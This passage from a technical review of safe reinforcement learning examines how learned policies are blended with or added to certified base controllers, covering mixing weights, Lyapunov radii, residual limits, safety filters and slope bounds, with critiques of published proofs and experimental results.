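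The size of a matrix, such as |P|, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Adding the three effects gives

dV/dt ≤ −σ|s|² + 2|s|(|P|D + w|PB|C)

The helpful term grows with the square of the distance from the target, while the harmful terms grow only in proportion to the distance. V must therefore fall whenever |s| is greater than

R = 2|P|D/σ + w · 2|PB|C/σ

Model error sets the first part of R, which remains even if the learned policy has no authority. The second part is proportional to the learned policy's share. By the team's Theorem 2, the system converges to the ball of radius R and stays there. This is a form of input-to-state stability, with the learned policy as the input.

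Suppose the floor is 0.1 and the learned part equals w. The radius is 0.3 at λ = 4, 0.6 at λ = 1 and 1.1 at λ = 0. If the proof for the base policy holds only within a radius of 0.5, w can be at most 0.4, so λ must be at least 1.5.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used a simulated cart-pole, in which a cart moves sideways to keep a hinged pole upright. The team designed the H-infinity controller from a linear model whose masses and lengths were off by about 60 percent, then trained the mixture six times at each value of λ. The best results came at λ of about 4. With little weight on the base policy, performance was poor and varied widely between runs, while too much weight left the learner little room to improve.

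The second experiment used GPS recordings of cars following one another along eight miles of a single-lane public road. The learned policy controlled the acceleration of the fourth car in a chain of five and was rewarded for saving fuel and keeping its distance. The base policy was a crude rule that either accelerated or braked at a fixed rate. The best λ was about 5, which gives the learned policy one sixth of the weight in the average. The other cars' movements came from recordings, so the car behind could not react to the controlled one.

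The third was TORCS, a racing simulator in which the policies received 29 sensor readings and set the steering, throttle and brakes. The base policy was a simple hand-designed controller that could complete a lap, but slowly. Intermediate values of λ again beat both extremes, but a λ that changed with the learner's confidence produced the fastest laps.

Only the cart-pole experiment used an H-infinity base policy, so it is the only one relevant to the theorem. The largest deviation recorded during training shrank as λ rose, as the formula for R predicts. That supports the trend, but measuring where the system went doesn't test whether R is a correct bound.

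### The ball is not invariant

The proof of Theorem 2 shows that V decreases everywhere outside the ball. The next step, that the state therefore cannot leave the ball, is wrong unless V depends only on the distance from the target. The level sets of V are usually ellipses, so the state can move from the short axis of an ellipse toward its long axis, getting farther from the target while V keeps decreasing.

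Take V = x² + 4y² and the loop

dx/dt = −0.1x + 2y

dy/dt = −0.5x − 0.1y

An H-infinity design can produce this loop, and V falls from every starting point. But a state starting at x = 0 and y = 1, a distance of 1 from the target, moves out to a distance of 1.72 before it spirals in. Because the loop is linear, the same happens at every scale, so no ball around the target is invariant.

The set that the system cannot leave is the smallest level set of V that contains the ball. *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Ultimate Boundedness of Dynamical Systems* (2015) states the result in this form for V = sᵀPs, and *A Lyapunov-like Characterization of Predefined-Time Stability* (2019) uses the same kind of set for more general V. If the largest eigenvalue of P is κ times the smallest, the ellipse extends to √κ · R. In this example κ is 4, so every radius doubles:

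| λ | Learned share | Radius R in the theorem | Farthest point of the invariant ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5.7 | 15% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The ellipse must fit inside the region where the base policy's proof holds, because the bounds on V may fail outside that region. With a region of radius 0.5, the largest permissible learned share drops from 40 to 15 percent. The starting point must also lie inside an ellipse that fits. The error is easy to fix, because the designer already has P and can calculate κ from it. But anyone who sets λ from the published formula may give the learned policy too much authority.

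### A share limits nothing by itself

The derivation also relies on C, the largest difference between the two policies' commands. Cheng and colleagues assume such a bound exists, but their algorithm does not enforce it. A learned policy with a fifth of the weight can cancel the effect of averaging by producing commands five times as large. Training may encourage this, since the reward depends on what the averaged command does.

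Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, object that the two policies may behave entirely differently when the state is far from its target. They add that there is little point in combining policies that are already similar. The second objection is overstated, because R depends on the product wC, so a small share can make a large difference tolerable. The first objection is serious, and they support it with a theorem about linear systems with at least two variables and enough independent commands to act on all of them. For almost any stable linear base controller and any fixed weights, there is another stable controller whose average with the base controller is unstable.

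For example, suppose that in one time step the base policy gives x' = 4y and y' = 0, while the learned policy gives x' = 0 and y' = 4x. Either policy alone brings every state to the target within two steps. An equal average gives x' = 2y and y' = 2x, which doubles the state's distance from the target at every step. The average is unstable for any learned share between about 7 and 93 percent. The difference between the commands grows in proportion to the state here, so no constant C bounds it across all states.

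An engineer can enforce the bound by clipping u_learned − u_base to a maximum size C before multiplying it by the weight w. The correction is then at most wC in magnitude, and this product is a better measure of the learned policy's authority than w alone. A 20 percent share of a difference of 10 gives the learned policy as much authority as a 50 percent share of a difference of 4, since both produce a correction of 2.

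The floor depends on D, which has to bound the model error for every command the system might receive. If the model has the wrong mass, its error grows with the force applied, so larger learned commands can raise the floor too.

### Weights that follow the learner's confidence

In the adaptive version of their method, Cheng and colleagues recalculate λ at every step:

λ = λ_max(1 − e^(−c|δ|))

Here c is a tuning constant and δ is the *temporal difference error*, which measures how badly the learner predicted its future reward at the previous step. A large error suggests that the learner is in an unfamiliar state, so the base policy gets more weight.

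The Lyapunov argument allows λ to change, because the same V works for every value, but the radius must then be calculated from the smallest λ that occurs. Under this rule, λ falls to 0 when the prediction is exact. The radius in the example is then 1.1, and the ellipse extends to 2.2, far outside the region where the base policy's proof holds. Setting a minimum for λ would restore the guarantee. Accurate reward predictions are also poor evidence of stability, since a learner can accurately predict that its policy will let the pole fall.

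Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, use a second network to set the weight for each state. The base policy uses *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead with an approximate model, subject to the safety limits, then carries out the first step and plans again. The base policy starts with at least 99.9 percent of the weight. The second network then adjusts the weight to maximise the learner's estimate of future reward. Rarely visited states influence this training less, so the base policy tends to keep its weight there for longer.

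In four simulated tasks (two versions of blood-glucose control, a chemical reactor and a cart-pole), the mixture had no failures in the first 100 training episodes of any of five runs. The learner alone failed in 19 to 99 of every 100 episodes, depending on the task. The result is strong, but 500 episodes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6 percent.

The accompanying theorem gives much less assurance. It bounds the difference in expected reward between the mixture and the base policy, in proportion to the learned share, but this does not establish stability or safety. The bound is also multiplied by the number of possible states, which is infinite in continuous-state tasks like these. The proof applies the weight at the starting state to every later state, although the method is designed to vary that weight between states. Tian and colleagues also prove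 that if the learner converges to the best policy, the base policy's weight goes to zero. The final system then runs on the learned policy alone and inherits no guarantee from the base policy.

Giving the learned policy more authority can be safer. When Tian and colleagues varied two parameters of the simulated patient, failures occurred only when both were at or below about three-eighths of their values in the base policy's model. The base policy caused all of these failures, and the system recovered as the learned policy took over.

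Li and colleagues prove stability by allowing the learned policy's share only to fall. The share starts at 100 percent and drops by at least a fixed amount at every step until it reaches zero, unless the state reaches the target exactly before then. Once the share is zero, the base policy acts alone, and it stabilises the system if the model error is small enough. The theorem therefore covers long-run behaviour, and the state can deviate far from the target before the base policy takes over. If the share falls by one percentage point per step, the learned policy keeps some influence for up to 100 steps, and a bound on the state that grows by 10 percent per step would grow almost 14,000-fold in that time. In cart-pole tests, with a base policy built on a model with about 50 percent error, the method stabilised the pole from large starting angles at which two of the four learned policies failed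 on their own.

*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) mixes a learned forecast with a standard one before a controller plans its commands. The mix depends on the confidence, which is calculated from past prediction errors once the true values are known. Its theorems limit how much the total cost can exceed the best possible cost. Satisfying the constraints depends on a separate assumption that the system can stay within its limits under every disturbance in a known range.

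### Weights that follow the distance to the boundary

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, tested an adaptive mixture modelled on these methods, with a weight tuned only for performance. They compared it with a hard switch to the base policy near the edge of the safe set, and with their own method, AutoSafe. The table gives the average number of safety violations over five runs:

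| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose | Quadrotor drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Mixture tuned for performance | 39.8 | 0 | 47,150 | 961 |
| Hard switch | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cao and colleagues observed that the tuned mixture's violations rose sharply as the base policy's weight fell. On the cart-pole, the reported standard deviation of 89.0 is possible only if one of the five runs had all the violations, about 199. A developer who tried the method once would probably have seen no violations.

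AutoSafe ties the weight to a Lyapunov function instead. Let m be the safety margin, scaled to run from 1 well inside the safe set to 0 at its boundary. The base policy's weight is

(e^(p(1−m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

This is 0 when m is 1 and rises to 1 at the boundary. The sharpness p is learned. Halfway to the boundary, the base policy has 38 percent of the weight if p = 1 and 8 percent if p = 5. The learned policy can therefore have nearly full authority in the interior but none at the boundary, where a hard trigger also gives the base policy full control. The boundary is a level set of V, so in continuous time and with an accurate model, the base policy keeps the state inside it however bad the learned policy is. This guarantees safety, but the state may still fail to converge.

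The method in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) similarly calculates, at each step, the smallest base-policy weight that meets a safety constraint with high probability. This weight is zero if the learned command is already safe.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that mixtures with state-dependent weights are hard to certify. Opposing commands from the two policies can cancel, and the system may come to rest at a point where neither policy alone would have left it. They therefore use a hard switch, which hands control to the base policy when a prediction shows the state leaving the region from which that policy can recover. On a real wheeled robot, predicting 15 steps ahead kept the robot within its safety limit in every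 configuration, while predicting one step ahead failed to do so in any of them because the model left out some of the robot's dynamics.

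## Residual learning on a drivetrain and a robot arm

Residual reinforcement learning adds a learned command to the base policy's full command instead of averaging the two. Two groups proposed it in 2018. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues had a robot arm insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-written controller succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, with or without the correction. When they were misaligned, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts alone and 15 of 20 with a correction that took under three hours to learn. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues improved on existing controllers in six simulated manipulation tasks. Later work changed the base policy. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses a policy trained to imitate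 demonstrations, and *Residual MPC* (2025) uses a model predictive controller for walking robots.

Johannink and colleagues point out that a well-designed base controller makes the arm's own tracking error shrink exponentially "if the learned controller is neglected". Their stability argument therefore doesn't cover the correction, and their method doesn't limit the correction's size based on what the base controller can tolerate. Later researchers have tried to add such a limit.

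### Fixed and proportional limits

A group at Ghent University in Belgium caps the learned command, a method it calls *constrained residual reinforcement learning*. It has studied two kinds of cap, and *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formulas for both. Let π be the network's output, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With a fixed limit r, the system receives

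u = u_base + rπ

and with a proportional limit b, it receives

u = u_base(1 + bπ)

A fixed limit is the amplitude limit described in the small-gain section. A proportional limit of 0.2 lets the network raise or lower the base command by up to a fifth, so the largest correction it can make grows with the size of the base command.

A proportional limit acts as a gain limit whenever the base command is itself proportional to the error. In the scalar example the base policy is u = −0.7x. Writing d for bπ, the loop becomes

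x' = 1.2x − 0.7(1 + d)x = (0.5 − 0.7d)x, with |d| ≤ b

The worst correction is d = −b, which weakens the base policy as much as the limit allows. Each step then multiplies the error by 0.5 + 0.7b, so the error shrinks if b < 0.714. This is the same as the earlier condition g < 0.5, because the correction's size is at most 0.7b|x|.

| Proportional limit b | Worst-case factor per step | Bound on disturbance amplification |
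|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.714 | 1 | none |

The loop remains stable under much more strengthening of the base command than weakening. With d positive, it stays stable until 0.5 − 0.7d reaches −1, at d = 2.14. The base command can therefore grow to more than three times its normal size, but it cannot fall below 29 percent of normal. An engineer could use this to set a loose upper limit and a tight lower one, whereas a single symmetric b must satisfy the tighter of the two.

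Many base policies also issue a command when there is no error. A speed controller with an integral term, which adds up past errors, keeps commanding torque at a steady speed to overcome drag. With a proportional limit of 0.2, the network's correction can then be as large as a fifth of that torque even when the speed is exactly right. The correction therefore behaves partly like a disturbance whose size depends on the load. The small-gain calculation still works if it uses the gain from an added command to the base policy's own command. In the scalar example that gain is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the margin is 1/1.4 = 0.714, as before.

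The Ghent group first tested both limits on a slider-crank, a machine in which a rotating crank pushes a slider back and forth. *Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the experiment, which varied the limits to see how they affected safety during learning and performance afterwards. According to the 2023 article, the proportional limit gave a larger improvement after training than the fixed limit did, for the same loss of performance during training. The group attributes this to the fixed limit allowing as large a correction when the base command is tiny as when it is large.

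The 2021 paper also uses Lyapunov theory to prove stability for a broad class of mechatronic closed loops (machines under electronic control). A similar argument works for the scalar example with V = |x|. Each step multiplies V by at most 0.5 + 0.7b, whatever the network does, so the state converges if b is below 0.714. This guarantee covers the network's random behaviour early in training as well as the finished policy.

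### Four corrections on one drivetrain

The 2023 article covers a harder system, a simulated drivetrain with two different electric motors turning the same axle. Its controllers form a *cascade*, in which each controller's output is the next one's instruction. A speed controller sets the total torque, a second controller divides that torque between the motors, and each motor has a controller for its magnetic flux. The group added a correction with a proportional limit of 0.2 to each of the four controllers and trained the corrections to reduce the average error in speed.

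Each run used five and a half hours of simulated driving for training and a separate hour for testing. Over 20 runs the corrections reduced the average speed error by 14.7 percent. The group also tested weaker designs:

| Design of the learned part | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Four separate learners, trained at the same time | 0.5% |
| One network that does not model how each correction alters the next command | 1.1% |
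| Four separate learners, trained one after another | 10.9% |
| One network whose shared layers learn only from the speed correction | 11.3% |
| Full design | 14.7% |

The two weakest designs failed for related reasons, and several of their runs never produced a useful policy. When four learners train at once, each has to adapt to a system that the other three keep changing. A single network avoids that problem, but it also has to learn how its correction to the torque will alter the commands further down. The full design therefore contains copies of the base controllers, which calculate each lower command from the corrected one above it. Since every design had the same authority, the limit of 0.2 restricted how much harm the corrections could do but did not make them useful.

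Limits in a cascade can compound. Suppose the network can raise or lower both the total torque and the first motor's share of it by up to 20 percent, and the base controller would choose the same share at the corrected torque. The first motor then receives 144 percent of its original command when both corrections are at their upper limit, and 64 percent when both are at their lower limit. The total torque still changes by only 20 percent, so the vehicle's speed may look normal while one motor works much harder than its designer intended.

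The effect of a proportional limit also depends on where the scale has its zero. The controller that divides the torque outputs the first motor's share. The network can lower a share of 1 by 0.2 but cannot change a share of 0, although the two cases differ only in which motor supplies the torque. The 2023 article acknowledges that the correction must be zero whenever the base command is zero, and that this will not suit every application.

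The group also varied the limit. A larger limit left more room for improvement but made larger losses possible during training, and the article suggests raising it step by step while watching the system. This is sensible for tuning performance but risky for finding the margin. In the scalar example, raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the worst-case amplification from 2.8 to 4.5, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 increases it from 12.5 to 100. Watching the system would not reveal this increase if the learner happened to push in helpful directions.

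The article gives no stability proof for the drivetrain itself. It analyses linear cascades one frequency at a time. If each level passes on at most s times any disturbance, corrections of equal size at three levels have a combined effect proportional to s + s² + s³. This sum is 0.875 for s = 0.5, 3 for s = 1 and 7.1 for s = 1.5, so one badly tuned frequency range can undo the benefit of the cascade. The group argues that the same principles hold for slightly nonlinear systems, but concedes that these principles are still far from practical. The simulated drivetrain can switch one motor off completely when the other takes the full load, which is hard to call a slight nonlinearity. The evidence for safe training is that the speed error rose only a little, but an average speed error does not show whether a motor or shaft ever exceeded its limits.

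### A base policy that resists its own correction

The base policy responds to a learned correction as it would to a disturbance, because both reach the system as an unexpected extra command. Strong disturbance rejection therefore limits the damage a badly behaved learner can do, but it also limits how much a good learner can improve performance. *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* describes these as conflicting design criteria. In the extreme case, exploration has no visible effect, and the learner can find out only that its actions make no difference.

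In the scalar example, a constant correction of size c moves the state by 2c under the base policy u = −0.7x, but by only c under the stronger policy u = −1.2x. The conflict is mild here because the engineer can double the correction's amplitude limit, which restores its influence without making the worst deviation it can cause larger than under the weaker policy. This works only until the actuator reaches its limit.

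An integral term makes the problem harder to fix. Suppose the network steadily adds 20 percent to the torque of a vehicle at constant speed. The vehicle speeds up slightly, the integral term responds, and the base command falls by a sixth. The speed then returns to its original value, and giving the network more authority doesn't change that. The correction can still help while the speed is changing, before the integral term has compensated.

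The Ghent group proposes that the base controller suppress fast disturbances, which include much of the random exploration, but let slow ones have a measurable effect. The drawback is that slow natural disturbances, such as a change of load, also affect the system. On the drivetrain, the corrections were slow compared with the base policy, since the network chose a new action every 1.5 seconds while the speed controller ran 50 times a second.

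Another option is to add the correction to the target instead of the command. A base policy that tracks its target closely will then carry out the correction instead of cancelling it. In a cascade of controllers, this happens automatically at every level except the last, because each controller's corrected command is the next controller's target. A correction to the target needs its own limit, because shifting the target shifts the state by about the same amount, and the shifted state must remain in the safe set.

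### A limit that follows the energy the base policy can spare

A limit on a correction can also depend on the current state. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* calculates such a limit for a six-jointed robot arm. The base policy has two parts. A model predictive controller plans the torques, and a *disturbance observer* compares the torque the arm should have needed with the torque it received, treats the difference as a disturbance, and cancels it. The observer filters out changes faster than about 1.8 cycles per second to avoid reacting to sensor noise, so it misses fast disturbances and some friction. The learned policy is meant to cancel the rest.

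Let x be the tracking error, which combines the position and velocity errors of all the joints. The Lyapunov function V is the lowest cost the planner can find from the current error. With a leftover disturbance of size |d|, the analysis assumes that V changes in one step by at most

−σ|x|² + k|d|

The first term is the energy the base policy dissipates, and the second is the most energy the disturbance can add. For the error to settle within a radius r, the disturbance must add no more energy than the base policy dissipates at that radius, so |d| can be at most σr²/k. This is the residual budget from the small-gain section.

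Now add a learned torque of size ρ. In the worst case it points the same way as the disturbance, and the two together put back σr² + kρ. V does not rise as long as this is no more than σ|x|², which gives

ρ ≤ (σ/k)(|x|² − r²)

At |x| = r the limit is zero, because the disturbance budget already accounts for everything the base policy dissipates there. Closer to the target the base policy dissipates less, so the learned policy gets no authority. Farther out the base policy dissipates more than the disturbance budget needs, and the limit grows with the square of the error. One line of code enforces the limit by scaling the learned torque down to size ρ without changing its direction. In the scalar example, with V = |x|, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.5(|x| − R), which is the old gain limit with a dead zone of radius R around the target.

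The derivation shows only that V cannot rise, which is weaker than what the paper concludes. At the limit, the disturbance and the correction together add back exactly what the base policy dissipates, so V does not have to fall. In the scalar example with R = 0.2, a state at 1 can receive a disturbance of 0.1 and a correction of 0.4. The next state is then 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1, so the state can stay at 1 forever. Multiplying the limit by any factor below 1 would restore convergence.

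The team multiplied the exact limit on the learned torque by 3.5 because it was too small to be useful. The team estimated σ = 9.65 and k = 2.02, and set r to 0.05. At an error of 0.1, which is typical while the arm is catching up with its target, according to the paper, the exact limit allows a learned torque of about 0.04 newton-metres. The policy has to cancel disturbances on the order of 1 newton-metre. The deployed version uses the larger limit, capped at 3 newton-metres.

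This change weakens the guarantee. In the paper's formula, the guaranteed radius grows from r to √(r² + 3k/σ), or from 0.05 to about 0.79. An error of that size entirely in one joint's position would be about 45 degrees. The formula contains the cap of 3 but not the factor of 3.5, so a plain fixed limit of 3 newton-metres would give the same guarantee. The dependence on the state still keeps the learned correction small near the target, but it no longer improves the worst case.

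Even the larger radius depends on estimates. The team took σ from the 10th percentile of the dissipation recorded in simulation and k from the 90th percentile of the sensitivity, so up to a tenth of the recorded steps may violate the inequality that the proof requires at every step. The radius also assumes that the leftover disturbance stays within its budget of only about 0.012 newton-metres. Even with no correction, a disturbance of 1 newton-metre would give a settling radius of about 0.46.

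In practice the arm performed well:

| Test | Tracking error, base policy | With the correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated circle | 48.0 mm | 24.4 mm | 49% |
| Simulated figure of eight | 32.7 mm | 27.4 mm | 16% |
| Real circle | 25.7 mm | 18.5 mm | 28% |
| Real figure of eight | 27.8 mm | 23.1 mm | 17% |

The team trained the policy only in simulation. It then tested the real arm with a 500-gram weight attached and an oscillating disturbance, and averaged the results over ten trials. In another test, the team shook the base of the real arm, a disturbance absent from training, and the correction reduced the error by 38 percent.

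The team also tested the limit in simulation by replacing the learned policy with one that always pushed as hard as it could in the direction of the disturbance. The error stayed within the theoretical bound with the limit, but grew far beyond that of the base policy alone without it. A limit can also help during training by keeping the learner away from extreme states that would otherwise dominate what it learns. Without the limit, the learner's reward collapsed at one point and took tens of iterations to recover, while the team saw no such collapse with it.

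### Correcting a frozen learned policy

The base policies so far came from control engineers, who could supply a gain or a Lyapunov function. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) start instead from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They freeze its weights and add a correction that learns while the robot is running, so the robot can recover when its mass, its motors or the ground suddenly change.

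The *Stability Alignment Gate* regulates the learned correction's authority. It caps the correction's size, both overall and at each joint, and shrinks the correction at any joint where it opposes the base action. It gives the correction more authority while performance is poor and at any joint whose error persists.

The team proves that the gate leaves the agreeing part of a correction unchanged, multiplies the opposing part by a chosen factor between 0 and 1, and never makes the correction larger. They say this is "not a stability theorem". They assume that the base action still stabilises the robot after the change, and that the base policy keeps deviations bounded within some range of conditions. They describe the bounded deviations as an observed regime, not a certified property.

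The direction rule makes sense in the scalar example, where the loop tolerates d up to 2.14 when the correction agrees with the base policy but only up to 0.714 when it opposes it. If the gate halves every opposing correction, the proportional limit can rise from 0.714 to 1.43. The signs are harder to interpret on a robot. The simulated four-legged Go1 receives joint positions as commands, so the sign of a command depends on where the designer put zero for that joint, and opposing it may or may not push the robot towards a fall. The team acknowledges that the test depends on the choice of coordinates.

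Everything about recovery is a measurement. The team counted the simulation steps that the Go1 needed to regain half of the reward it lost after a change. When its mass rose by 15 percent, the frozen policy took 1,950 steps alone and 168 with the correction. When friction rose to 2.1 times its normal value, the frozen policy did not recover within 4,500 steps. The team used that case to compare the gate's rules with the size of the learned part:

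| Rules in force | 1,000 features | 2,500 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 4,500 | over 4,500 | over 4,500 |
| Size cap | 3,751 | 3,834 | 777 |
| Size cap and direction | 451 | 448 | 489 |
| Those two and overall performance | 400 | 409 | 448 |
| Full gate | 201 | 189 | 339 |

Jayasinghe and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on regulating the correction than on making it more expressive. The table mostly supports this, though when only a size cap limited the correction, the largest network recovered about five times as fast as the others. The direction rule made the most difference for the two smaller networks. In the test with added mass, removing only that rule increased the recovery time from 168 steps to 3,367.

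The correction did not extend the range of changes the robot could survive. With and without it, the Go1 stayed upright under mild motor faults and failed under the most severe one. The evidence from real hardware is thin. On a robot arm with weakened motors, the average recovery time fell from 498 steps to 401 over ten trials, but the results varied widely. If the trials were independent, the difference is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

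*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) presents another method from the same group. It limits the size of the correction by capping its gain, weights and inputs, and reduces the gain step by step when performance is normal. The team states that it provides no formal stability guarantees. In simulation, the method raised the reward by up to 66 percent on a two-legged runner and 53 percent on a humanoid after moderate faults, and the team saw no instability. The size limit holds whatever the fault, but nobody has calculated how large a correction the frozen policy can tolerate, so there is no margin to compare the limit with.

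### A safety filter that acted on most steps

A designer can also let the learned policy propose any command and change the command only when it would break a stability condition. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) built such a filter for robot arms in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*. The filter requires a Lyapunov function V to fall at a set rate. For an arm, the rate of change of V depends linearly on the torques, so a simple formula gives the torques closest to the policy's proposal that meet the condition. V is a neural network trained alongside the policy.

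On a simulated seven-jointed arm, the filter changed the torques on about 70 percent of steps in many training runs. Nine versions of the reward, each used to continue training from the same kind of partly trained checkpoint, barely changed that figure. Training from scratch with a reward that encouraged the policy to cooperate with the filter lowered it to 36 percent. Continuing from the checkpoint with the same reward gave 71 percent, so the drop depended on the starting point and not on the reward alone. V had adapted to the earlier policy and penalised departures from it. A companion paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026), attributes the high rate to training the policy and the filter as adversaries, not to a structural limit. The run from scratch supports this explanation, although a filter that acts on more than a third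 of steps is still doing much of the controlling.

The correction could do little to improve control of this arm because the base policy already had an exact model of it. The base policy's average error was 0.162 radians. With the correction and filter, the error was 0.165 radians after a fresh start and between 0.178 and 0.186 in the nine runs with a high intervention rate. Limiting the learned torque would not have been enough to ensure safety, because the filter's changes to the torque also had to be right.

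On a simulated two-jointed arm, the filter's changes can make tracking much worse. The learned policy could add at most 10 newton-metres of torque. With a 0.4-kilogram payload, the full method cut the tracking error by 41 percent, but with no payload the error rose from 0.5 radians to 22. The size of the filter's change equals the amount by which a command violates the condition, divided by a measure of how strongly the torques affect V. In some states this measure is almost zero, so a tiny violation or rounding error produces a huge torque.

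The stability theorem assumes that in states where the torques cannot affect V, V already falls fast enough. Cirrincione and Fagiolini can check this only from samples, and they report that their statistical bound is not useful above ten dimensions, while the state of the seven-jointed arm has 35 dimensions. Switching the filter off wherever the divisor is very small reduced the instability on the two-jointed arm but did not remove it, which suggests that the learned policy also contributed.

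## Limits on the slope of a correction and on its weights

A cap on a correction's size limits how far it can push the system, but not how sharply it reacts to a small change in the state. In the scalar example, x' = 0.5x + c, let the correction be c = x, clipped to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. Close to the target the loop becomes

x' = 0.5x + x = 1.5x

so errors grow by half at every step until the clip takes effect. The state then settles at 0.02 or −0.02. The cap has kept it near the target, but the target is no longer a stable resting point. With c = −2x and the same clip, the state ends up jumping between 0.0067 and −0.0067 at every step, which could wear out a valve or a motor.

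Limiting the correction's *slope*, the change in its output divided by the change in its input, prevents this. Engineers call a limit on the size of the slope over all inputs a *Lipschitz bound*. If the correction is zero at the target and its slope stays between −g and g, its size never exceeds g|x|, which is the gain limit from the small-gain section. An engineer can bound a network's slope from its weights before the system runs, whereas enforcing a gain limit during operation requires measuring x. If the network outputs a small constant k at the target, the state still ends up within k/(0.5 − g) of the target.

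### One certificate for a whole set of policies

In *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) bound the partial derivative of each command with respect to each measurement, which is the slope of the command when only that measurement changes. Each pair of measurement and command has its own lower and upper bounds. Their method assumes that the system is already stable without the learned policy, so an unstable system first needs a base policy to stabilize it. During training, the learner also adds random exploration to its commands.

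The certificate establishes a finite gain from e to the state. For a system that starts at its target, the total squared deviation up to any time is at most γ² times the total squared exploration up to that time. The same bound applies to other disturbances that enter through the commands.

To prove this, Jin and Lavaei split each command into parts, one for each measurement. The part q that comes from measurement x_j lies between ax_j and bx_j, so the product (bx_j − q)(q − ax_j) is never negative. A computer then looks for a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx and non-negative weights λ, one for each pair, such that

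dV/dt + Σ λ(bx_j − q)(q − ax_j) < γ|e|² − |x|²/γ

for every nonzero combination of x, q and e. This is the matrix inequality, and standard solvers can test it efficiently once γ is fixed. For any policy within the bounds, the sum on the left is never negative. Dropping it leaves dV/dt < γ|e|² − |x|²/γ, and adding this up over time gives the gain bound.

The inequality does not contain the network's weights, so one solution covers every policy within the bounds. This includes a policy that changes while it learns, because the same V works at every moment. Jin and Lavaei assume that the policy outputs zero at the target, which the slope bounds do not guarantee. Training can shift the network's output there, and the shift acts as a lasting disturbance.

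The small-gain condition describes the whole policy with one number, while this test can use the sign of each slope. In the scalar example, suppose the engineer knows that the correction mostly pushes towards the target, with a slope between −L and 0.1L. Each step then multiplies the error by a factor between 0.5 − L and 0.5 + 0.1L, and the loop is stable for any L below 1.5, three times the limit for a slope of unknown sign. The test can also use the controller's structure. If a command does not depend on a measurement, both slope bounds for that pair are zero.

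Wider bounds admit more policies, so the smallest workable γ can only rise, as the amplification bound did in the small-gain section. If the bounds are wide enough, the inequality has no solution. The test then can't determine whether any particular policy is stable, and some policies within the bounds may be. For linear systems, Jin and Lavaei prove that the inequality has a solution whenever the loop is stable for every way the separate parts could vary within their bounds. The remaining conservatism comes from treating the parts as independent, which they aren't in a real policy.

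### Aircraft in formation and a power grid

Jin and Lavaei tested the method in two simulations. In the first, four aircraft had to take up a formation, and each learned policy received only the distances to neighbouring aircraft. In the second, generators in a standard model of the New England power grid had to restore the grid's frequency after a disturbance. Existing controllers stabilised both systems before learning began.

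| Information used in the test | Largest certified slope, aircraft | Largest certified slope, grid |
|---|---|---|
| One overall slope limit | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each command uses | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the usual sign of each slope | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The learned policies reduced the cost of a typical manoeuvre from 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft, and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid. Whenever the network exceeded the slope limit, the training program scaled down the weights of every layer by the same factor. Without a limit, the grid policy performed slightly better at first, but it began to deteriorate after about 500 training iterations. As its slope kept growing, it eventually lost all its gains and started to destabilise the grid.

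The certificates in the last row of the table are weaker than the others because they depend on the signs of the slopes, which Jin and Lavaei inferred from the slopes they observed during training. Rescaling the layers limits a slope's size but not its sign, so a slope could change sign in an unfamiliar state, and a certificate for 2.5 would then no longer apply. The aircraft policies also stayed within the limit of 1.2, which does not depend on signs.

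Both certificates also assume that the angles stay within limits, 90 degrees of roll for the aircraft and 60 degrees of phase difference between generators. A finite gain limits the total deviation over time but does not by itself show that the angles stay within these limits, so an engineer would have to check this separately.

### From a box of weights to a convex set

Earlier work limited the weights themselves. Kretchmar (2000) proved stability for a neural controller whose weights change during learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, by Anderson, Young and colleagues, describes such a method for a learning network added to an ordinary controller. A stability test finds a box around the current weights within which the control loop is guaranteed to be stable. The network learns freely until its weights reach the edge of the box, and the test then calculates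 a new box around them.

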